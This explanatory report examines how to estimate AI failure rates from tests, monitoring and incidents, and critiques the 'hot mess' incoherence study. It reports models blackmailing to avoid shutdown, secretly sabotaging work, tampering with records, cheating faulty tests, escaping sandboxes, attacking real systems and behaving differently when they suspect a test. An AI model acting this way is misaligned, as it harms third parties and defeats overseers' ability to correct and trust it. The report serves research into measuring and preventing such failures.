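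Neither the EU's rules nor California's produce public data on how much AI systems are used. NHTSA's crash reports don't include total mileage either, and the mileage figures for driverless cars come from a trade association and Waymo's own announcements. Chatbot companies have comparable numbers, such as conversations per month, and OpenAI's single disclosure about suicidal users was enough for a rough estimate. If companies regularly published such figures by age group and type of conversation, researchers could calculate rates for many of the harms they can now only count.

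## Tests of AI models: failure rates inside a chosen scenario

AI companies seldom publish how much people use their models, so outsiders can rarely calculate failure rates from real use. Researchers can instead write a scenario, run a model through it many times and count the failures. They can then calculate a failure rate because they know how many chances the model had to fail. That rate applies only to the chosen scenario, as with OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond their authorized target. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often the scenario comes up.

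### A 90% failure rate in a rare situation

The rate of a particular misbehavior in ordinary use is a sum over all the situations a model meets:

P(misbehavior) = sum over all situations of P(situation) × P(misbehavior given that situation)

A test measures how often a model fails in one situation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 90% of test runs, but the tested situation comes up only once in ten million uses. That situation then leads to 9 failures per 100 million uses. Another test might find failures in only 0.1% of runs, but if its situation comes up once in every 100 uses, it leads to 1,000 failures per 100 million. Journalists would probably report the 90%, although the other failure is over 100 times as common.

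Even a failure this rare could matter, because at a billion uses a day it would happen 90 times a day. That is a lot if each failure is a blackmail attempt.

How often the situation occurs is usually less certain than how often the model fails in it. A measured failure rate of 90% can't be far too low, because the true rate can't exceed 100%, but a guess that the situation occurs in one in ten million cases could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and more test runs wouldn't improve it.

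### The blackmail experiments

The best-known tests of this kind are in Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which put models from Anthropic and other companies to work in a simulated business. (Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.) Blackmail and other misconduct occurred in up to 96% of tests. The Jerusalem Post reported that misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or its assigned goals conflicted. In one run, Claude Opus 4 read internal emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

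The blackmail rate depends on three circumstances that the researchers arranged: the model had compromising information about someone, a motive to use it and a way to send a threat. If each held in one office task in 1,000, independently of the others, all three would coincide once in a billion tasks. But an agent that handles all of a company's email might always have the information and the means. Only the motive would then be rare, and all three would coincide once in 1,000 tasks.

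Some researchers doubt that such experiments show what they appear to show. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and it urges those who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes. For example, a reader of the blackmail transcript may infer that the model wanted to survive, when it may only have been continuing a story that the researchers had set up.

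Defenders reply that the tests show what is possible. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe the results of *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents. They argue that once someone has found a concrete case, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards. They also caution that they searched deliberately for interesting failures and that the frequencies they report are rough estimates.

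A single genuine case shows that a failure is possible, which is a good reply to the complaint that the evidence is anecdotal. But it doesn't show that the failure is common, and one transcript doesn't establish why the model acted as it did.

Controlled comparisons are better evidence about causes. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When models were told that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When they were told that developers would use the "compliant" label for that training instead, its error rate was 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% with the same change.

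Since the transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused the difference. But the percentages also depend on how the task is worded. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. In most of the remaining calls it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to choose one.

### The same models in different scenarios

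Lynch and colleagues also tested newer models in long simulated tasks, with 20 runs per model in each scenario. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company, and its colleagues have overruled its objections to an experiment. It can go along with the experiment, refuse, intervene openly without permission, or sabotage the work in secret. In another, the founder of a failing company asks the model to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. The researchers counted how often the model tampered with the company's records.

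| Model | Secret sabotage | Any unauthorized intervention, secret or open | Tampering with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

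Grok 4.3 rarely intervened in the first scenario but tampered with the records in almost every run of the second, possibly because it usually does what people ask. Such a model will do well in a test where the danger is disobedience, but badly when following instructions causes the harm. An average of the two results would not describe its behavior in either scenario.

The percentages are also imprecise. Gemini secretly committed sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. The researchers developed the sabotage scenario largely by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model's low rate may therefore only mean that they didn't look for the version most likely to make that model fail.

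Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But developers can train a model to handle a scenario they know about, so a lower failure rate on a well-known test is weaker evidence of general improvement than a lower rate on a new one.

### Agents that see others cheat

Even within one scenario, small changes in context can have a large effect on the failure rate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

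Working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. When agents were given one extra sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat listed there as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent in every network cheated in each round, and 64 others were planted to be honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall rate therefore depends on how many agents have cheating neighbors:

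overall rate = 44% × share with a cheating neighbor + 2% × share without one

About 6% of all agents cheat when 10% have a cheating neighbor, and about 27% cheat when 60% do. The share with a cheating neighbor also grows, because each new cheater exposes more agents. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first became visible. A 7% rate from testing the agents one at a time would have underestimated this by a factor of four.

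The gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect differences between the networks. In some of them, honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, which would reduce both the number of cheating neighbors and the number of agents that copied them. But Vaid's controlled experiments leave little doubt that exposure to cheating makes agents more likely to cheat. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated before an accepted cheat appeared in the record and 86% did afterwards. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%.

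The effect varied by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. When the large networks worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often cheating would start in a real team of agents.

Copying also violates an assumption behind most formulas for estimating failure rates, which is that each run is independent. Agents in a network that copy each other fail together, much as backup pumps do when they share a cause of failure. A hundred cheats in one network may all have started with a single agent, so they are much weaker evidence about the failure rate than a hundred cheats by agents working separately.

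### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

P(no failures in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails with probability p on each run, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases, so the upper limit on its cheating rate is about 3.5%.

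Ten of the twelve models in the sabotage scenario showed no secret sabotage in 20 runs each, or 200 runs in total. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.5% for their average rate. The limit for any one model is about 14% because it is based on only 20 runs.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues likewise found no confirmed sabotage when they tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI lab. But two, pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused some of the work. A model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it, so researchers applying the formula should leave refused runs out of n.

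Showing that a failure happens less than once in ten million uses would take about 30 million runs without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast rare failures from a smaller test. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it leads the model to produce a given behavior. The method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of queries to the highest likely to occur among a much larger number of queries.

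Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in 100 million among 10 queries, one in a million among 100 queries, and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The probability rises a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in queries. If that trend continued, the worst of 10,000 queries would produce the behavior about 1% of the time. A tester who only counted failures would almost certainly have seen none in the first 1,000 queries, and so would have had no warning of this increase.

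The extrapolation works only if later queries resemble the ones in the sample. An attacker searching for a query that makes the model fail draws from a different distribution than an ordinary user. The pattern in the example also has to flatten eventually, since no probability can exceed 100%, and a small sample may not show where it flattens.

### Rates from monitoring real use

Developers can also measure failures in real use, provided their monitoring detects them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's monitoring detected the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of responses. It detected clearly dishonest behavior and unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% each.

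The same summary gives a rate of 18–25% for destructive actions by Mythos Preview in a test where researchers supplied the beginning of the transcript and the model continued from there. The test and monitoring figures don't cover exactly the same behaviors, but the rates could differ this much even for a single behavior. The test covers situations that researchers chose because they expected trouble, while monitoring covers everything the model does.

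A failure rate per completion can also understate how often failures affect people who use the model for long tasks. If 0.01% of completions included a failure and each task took 1,000 completions, about 10% of tasks would include at least one failure, assuming the failures were independent. That share would be lower if failures clustered in a few difficult tasks.

Failure rates from monitoring include only the failures that the monitoring catches. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitoring systems on a serious incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. These rates are therefore better treated as minimum estimates unless the developer has measured how many failures the monitoring misses.

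### Seven runs among 481 million

That incident was one of four in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

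According to its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic first searched for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three. A fourth was in transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A preliminary scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other incident as serious.

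The four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same company. It is easy to calculate a rate from these figures, but the result depends almost entirely on the denominator:

| Search | Runs with an incident | Transcripts searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 6 | about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Widened search | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

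The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 even though Anthropic had found one more incident. Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they were not real opportunities for this failure. The rate should be based on the number of runs in which a model had both a hacking task and a working internet connection. The first search came closer to counting those runs, but it included some that only might have had a connection and missed some that did.

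All seven runs came from tests that asked the model to hack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. The company believes that such behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

In a separate incident, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, spread over 10 runs. According to Red Sky Alliance, the institute noted that its figure was a count and not a rate. Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but this combines models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, with a plausible range from about 11% to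 35%. The other models together took such actions in one of 79 runs, or about 1%.

### Rebuilding the incidents as tests

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. The company therefore built simulations based on the incidents, in which an automated auditor plays the outside world. In one, the model gets a hacking task it can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. In another, it can finish a task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. A third imitates parts of an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

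| Model | Severe harm in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was far worse than any other model in the hacking task, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic warns that the auditor tries to provoke misbehavior, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The company also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real use, so the 82% can't be converted into a rate per use.

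Anthropic also replayed the real transcripts, stopping just before a harmful step and letting different models choose what to do next. Opus 5 declined to continue every time in the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but it almost never declined in one from an unreleased research model. Either result alone would mislead a reviewer about how Opus 5 behaves in the other transcript.

Replays can also show which details change the failure rate. In the incident involving four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the transcript, the model acted against the target about 69% of the time, counting cases where it only read data. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%,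 and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The failure rate in practice may therefore depend heavily on how clearly people state what a model is allowed to do.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed milder cases in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

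Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and, on July 18, submitted an invented tip through a police form. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28.

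These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. To calculate a rate for the false tip, one would need to know how many webpages the model visited, how many had a similar form, and how often the model submitted one. If one page in 100,000 had such a form and the model submitted it half the time, it would file 5 false reports per million pages. An investigator who knew only of one report couldn't tell whether the model submits half the forms it finds, or submits all of them but finds half as many. The difference matters for prevention, because a model that submits every form fails at every opportunity.

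The October cases can't give reliable failure-mode shares either, because the mix of cases depends on what Anthropic looked for, just as the mix in an incident database depends on what its contributors look for.

### When a model suspects a test

A test can also give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it suspects that researchers are testing it. The measured rate is then an average:

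measured rate = share of runs with suspicion × failure rate with suspicion + share without suspicion × failure rate without suspicion

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 60% of runs. If it fails in 5% of those runs and 30% of the others, the measured failure rate is 15%, half the rate in real tasks where it suspects nothing. A test can also overstate the failure rate, because a model might act more recklessly when it thinks nothing is real. If it fails in 50% of the runs in which it suspects a test and 2% of the others, the measured rate is about 31%, roughly fifteen times the rate in those real tasks.

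It is hard to tell from a small study which is happening. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so what it writes is an imperfect measure of suspicion.

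In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking task where Mythos 5 did severe harm, the model described some part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. In 76% of those runs, it called the whole environment fake, and in the rest it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The task was a simulation, so the model was right that these parts were fake. This seems at first to support the view that tests exaggerate failure rates.

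But Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking systems on the real internet, so a model that treats a situation as fake can still cause real harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident at AISI using simulated versions of the original challenge. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior in tests as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

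The rates for newer models are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because of awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's hacking task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and they did less harm when they did. This favors the training explanation, although it rests on what the models wrote. Better training should also make harmful actions rarer in real use, whereas an improvement caused by awareness may be limited to tests. Either explanation could account for a fall from 82% to 31%, so researchers would need evidence from outside such tests to decide between them.

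## Breaking down model errors: the "hot mess" study and its critics

Researchers can also sort a model's errors by kind, which gives each failure mode's share of the errors instead of a failure rate. A prominent 2026 argument that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue harmful goals is based on shares of this type. These shares are easier to interpret when researchers also report how often the model was wrong, as in a recent exam for language models.

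### An exam that reports both quantities

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of wrong answers.

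Multiplying these two figures would be a mistake, because they describe different models. The 73% covers the wrong answers of all 18 models. The five best models gave only 9% of those wrong answers, while the two weakest gave a third, so the best models may make quite a different mix of errors. Across all 18 models, 9.4% of answers were wrong, so about 7% of all answers were wrong because of visual perception errors (0.094 × 0.73 ≈ 0.069).

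The 73% also depends on the choice of questions, 58% of which included an image. If only 10% had, and each kind of error had kept the same rate on the questions where it can occur, visual perception would have caused about a third of wrong answers. The error rates also aren't typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

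More reasoning did little to reduce the most common kind of error. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for consistently correct answers from 55% to about 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

The exam also measured whether models repeat their mistakes. Its questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the strictest score counts a group only if a model answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 92%. Its wrong answers made up 2.2% of the total, and it would have scored only about 70% if they had been spread at random. Instead, it got most questions right every time and a few wrong almost every time.

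If Astra answered a question wrong, three more attempts at it would all fail more than 90% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, they would all fail about half the time. The other 16 models fell between about 55% and 72%, with no clear link to accuracy, so Astra may be an exception and not the start of a trend. Even so, Astra would fail four attempts in a row on only about 2% of questions, compared with 16% for Flash-Lite.

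### How the "hot mess" score works

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) connected the consistency of errors to AI safety. They asked whether highly capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The research came from an Anthropic fellowship program.

The idea goes back to a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently each pursues a goal. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. This may be partly because clever animals and large companies do more kinds of things, which makes a single goal harder to see.

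To measure consistency directly, the researchers ran a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in the model's average answer, so it captures mistakes that the model makes every time. *Variance* is how much the individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

error = bias² + variance

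error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score near 1 means its errors are almost entirely inconsistent. The score measures the share of error that comes from inconsistency, so it doesn't show how large the total error is.

Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is right. We can write each answer as three numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, so it is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one. A model that always picks B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0). Its squared bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0.

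Another model answers A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. Its average answer is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives

bias² = 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06

error = 0.2 × 2 = 0.40

variance = 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34

error-incoherence = 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85

| Answers when A is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B 80%, A 10%, C 10% | 1.80 | 1.46 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
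| A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

A model that usually answers A varies exactly as much as one that usually answers B, but its score is more than four times as high because it makes fewer consistent errors. The model that is right 99% of the time has the highest score, so a model with a high score can be very reliable.

For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a different measure of error, based on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. They report that squared error led to similar conclusions.

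### Thirty attempts at each question

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. All were current in the summer of 2025, and far more capable models have since replaced them. The tasks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The models also tried to fix real software bugs in the SWE-bench benchmark and answered questions about topics such as their own survival.

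The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they put ten sets of sample questions in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the variance includes the effect of the prompt as well as chance. For the other tasks, they repeated the same prompt. When they asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers almost every time.

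The most robust finding of the "hot mess" study is that, in every task measured, the models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

The effect of model size was less uniform. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones. Both bias and variance fell with size, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 family did not.

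Hägele and colleagues also built a simpler test, in which small neural networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own and measured how far it ended from the lowest point. Larger networks ended closer to it, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

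Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. In a test with o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the example model that answers A 80% of the time, averaging ten answers would reduce variance from 0.34 to 0.034 and total error from 0.40 to 0.094. Error-incoherence would fall from 0.85 to 0.36, because the remaining error would be mostly bias. Averaging is harder to use when an AI acts in the world, since it often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

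Inconsistent errors may also need different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the score combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and fixes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines one such mechanism in repeated runs of AI agents from 11 model families. On tasks where an agent sometimes succeeds, its failed runs gradually drift away from the sequence of tools that successful runs share. Keeping the agent to that sequence should help with these tasks, but probably not with tasks it fails every time.

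### From variance to "industrial accidents"

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

They also conclude that if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than a perfect optimizer of the wrong goal, researchers should worry relatively more about *reward hacking* and other flaws in the goals that developers train for. In reward hacking, an AI earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted, much as the coding agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code just to pass a faulty test.

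This seems odd at first because reward hacking is itself a consistent error, but the paper divides bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the gap between that objective and what people intended. The study's tasks had clear right answers, so the researchers believe this gap played no meaningful role in their results.

They worry that this gap would dominate in settings with badly chosen objectives. Suppose variance accounts for 80 units of error and bias for 20, with 15 of those from failure to meet the objective and 5 from a flawed objective. (This assumes the two parts of the bias simply add up.) If better training removes 95% of the variance and of the failure to meet the objective, 4 and 0.75 units remain. The flawed objective still causes 5 units, because the training only makes the model better at pursuing it. Variance's share of the error then falls from 80%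 to 41%.

The study therefore predicts that as models improve, their errors may become less consistent on hard tasks with a sound objective but should eventually become more consistent when the objective is flawed. This is a good reason to study reward hacking, but it comes from the reasoning about bias and not from the experiments, which did not measure how often developers choose flawed objectives.

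### What "less likely" would require

The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". This could mean that when an AI fails, an accident is the more likely explanation, and the study provides some evidence for that claim about shares of failures. It could also mean that pursuit of misaligned goals will become rarer per task or per year, but judging that also requires knowing how the total error changes.

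On the science questions in the "hot mess" study, bias and variance were both higher where the models had reasoned longer, but variance rose more steeply. Consistent errors therefore increased, even though they made up a smaller share of the total. Hägele and colleagues expect developers to give AI longer tasks, and the finding on reasoning length is no reason to think that systematic failures will become rarer if they do.

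The results on model size are more encouraging, because bias fell as models grew. But developers usually give larger models harder work, and the two changes have opposing effects. The net result depends on how much error each adds or removes, which the ratio of variance to error doesn't measure. The ratio also covers all errors together, and the mix of bias and variance among catastrophes could be very different, as in the earlier example of slips and systematic errors.

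### A very accurate model with a high score

LessWrong user RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If both numbers are contributions to error, the model's error-incoherence is 99.9%. RobertM asks why that figure should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals that conflict with theirs.

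Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, he argued, the goal would change over time and differ between copies of the model. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained to pursue a harmful goal.

The ratio can't be reassuring by itself, because it would be the same if both numbers were 500 times as large. The tiny bias is reassuring only if the researchers measured it against the right target, since a model with almost no bias relative to a harmful objective would pursue that objective very reliably.

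RobertM adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein agrees. That is acceptable for a measure of consistency, but it makes a low incoherence score weak evidence that a model has a goal. A high score is also only weak evidence that the model has no goal.

### Inability, intention and concealment

A model can be consistently wrong because it can't do better or because it is pursuing a different goal. RobertM objects that these are different kinds of bias, and that the small networks in the step-by-step test clearly had the first kind. They missed the lowest point because they were not good enough at finding it. A decline in this kind of error as networks grow is evidence about their ability, but not much evidence about whether a much more capable AI would pursue harmful goals.

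The same is true of ordinary exam questions. A model that miscounts overlapping keys in a picture every time has a bias, but nobody would conclude that it is trying to miscount them. Unless researchers can separate such errors from deliberate ones, bias measures how consistent a model's errors are, not whether the model is misaligned.

Sohl-Dickstein answers that he isn't sure what a lack of "propensity" means in this objection, since a lack of ability can produce a tendency to behave in a certain way. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. Developers have often successfully predicted a large model's total error from the errors of smaller models. The split of that error into bias and variance can be extrapolated less reliably, because its trend with size differs across the model families and tasks in the study.

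A better argument for the study's relevance starts from some people's fear that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behavior. Such a system would know how to achieve its wrong goal, so its failures should usually be consistent. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against this fear, though the evidence is weak when it comes from science questions. Inconsistent decisions can also serve a consistent goal. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and would look incoherent to anyone who compared single decisions instead of winnings.

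Deliberate concealment is the hardest case. RobertM complains that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want, so its failures would count as bias.

This is correct as a definition, but a schemer that behaved well during tests would make only honest mistakes in them. If 90% of the error came from variance, its score would be 0.9, the same as that of a model with the same weaknesses and no hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their method requires a well-defined target, which restricts what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

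### Harder questions and longer reasoning

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why long reasoning goes with inconsistent errors. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 easy questions correctly and always gets the other two wrong, perhaps because of a misconception or a mistake in the answer key. Its error-incoherence on these questions is 0. On 100 hard questions with two options each, it might be unsure every time and answer correctly in 60% of attempts, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.6. The model is less consistent on the hard questions, but its longer reasoning need not be the cause.

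The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing attempts at the same question, split into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result.

The answer options might explain why the long half scores higher than the short half. For many questions, a short, plausible chain of reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while longer chains can lead to any of them. Suppose the model is right in 60% of attempts in both halves. If all the errors in the short half fall on one wrong option, the score is 0.60. If the errors in the long half are spread over three wrong options, at 20%, 10% and 10%, the score is about 0.73. This difference could come from the questions themselves, and it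 might appear with any model.

The correlation holds despite the objection, so long reasoning can still be a useful warning that an answer is unstable. But the objection weakens the idea that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic, and so does another of the study's results. When the researchers instructed models to use a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused inconsistency, one would expect error-incoherence to rise.

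Task length can affect errors differently outside such exams. An agent that works through hundreds of steps can make a random error at any of them, and later steps may build on that error. The bug-fixing results fit this explanation, since errors were less consistent in runs with more actions. But the agent may have taken more actions in those runs because it was already struggling and kept trying new approaches.

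### A score that rises with accuracy

The logarithmic measure of error also has a problem when each answer is a single letter. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, used the "hot mess" study's code to score invented sets of nine answers. A model that was right eight times out of nine had an error-incoherence of 1.000. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scored 0.125. A model that divided its answers evenly among three options scored 0.94, which made it slightly more coherent than the model that was right eight times.

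This happens because the method combines the answers in a way that gives nearly all the weight to the most common one. If that answer is correct, the bias almost disappears, and whatever error remains counts as variance. Over a whole set of questions, the score is roughly

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's most common answer / answers that are wrong

Suppose a small model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong, and 20 of its answers differ from its most common answer to the same question. Its score is 20/50, or 0.4. A larger model gets 10 wrong, and 8 of its answers differ from its most common answer, so its score is 8/10, or 0.8. The larger model's score is twice as high, although it changes its answer less than half as often.

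Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the study's data. They took the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions for each of the three downloadable model families and applied four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. In every family, the largest model scored lower than the smallest on all four measures, but the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had higher error-incoherence than the smallest.

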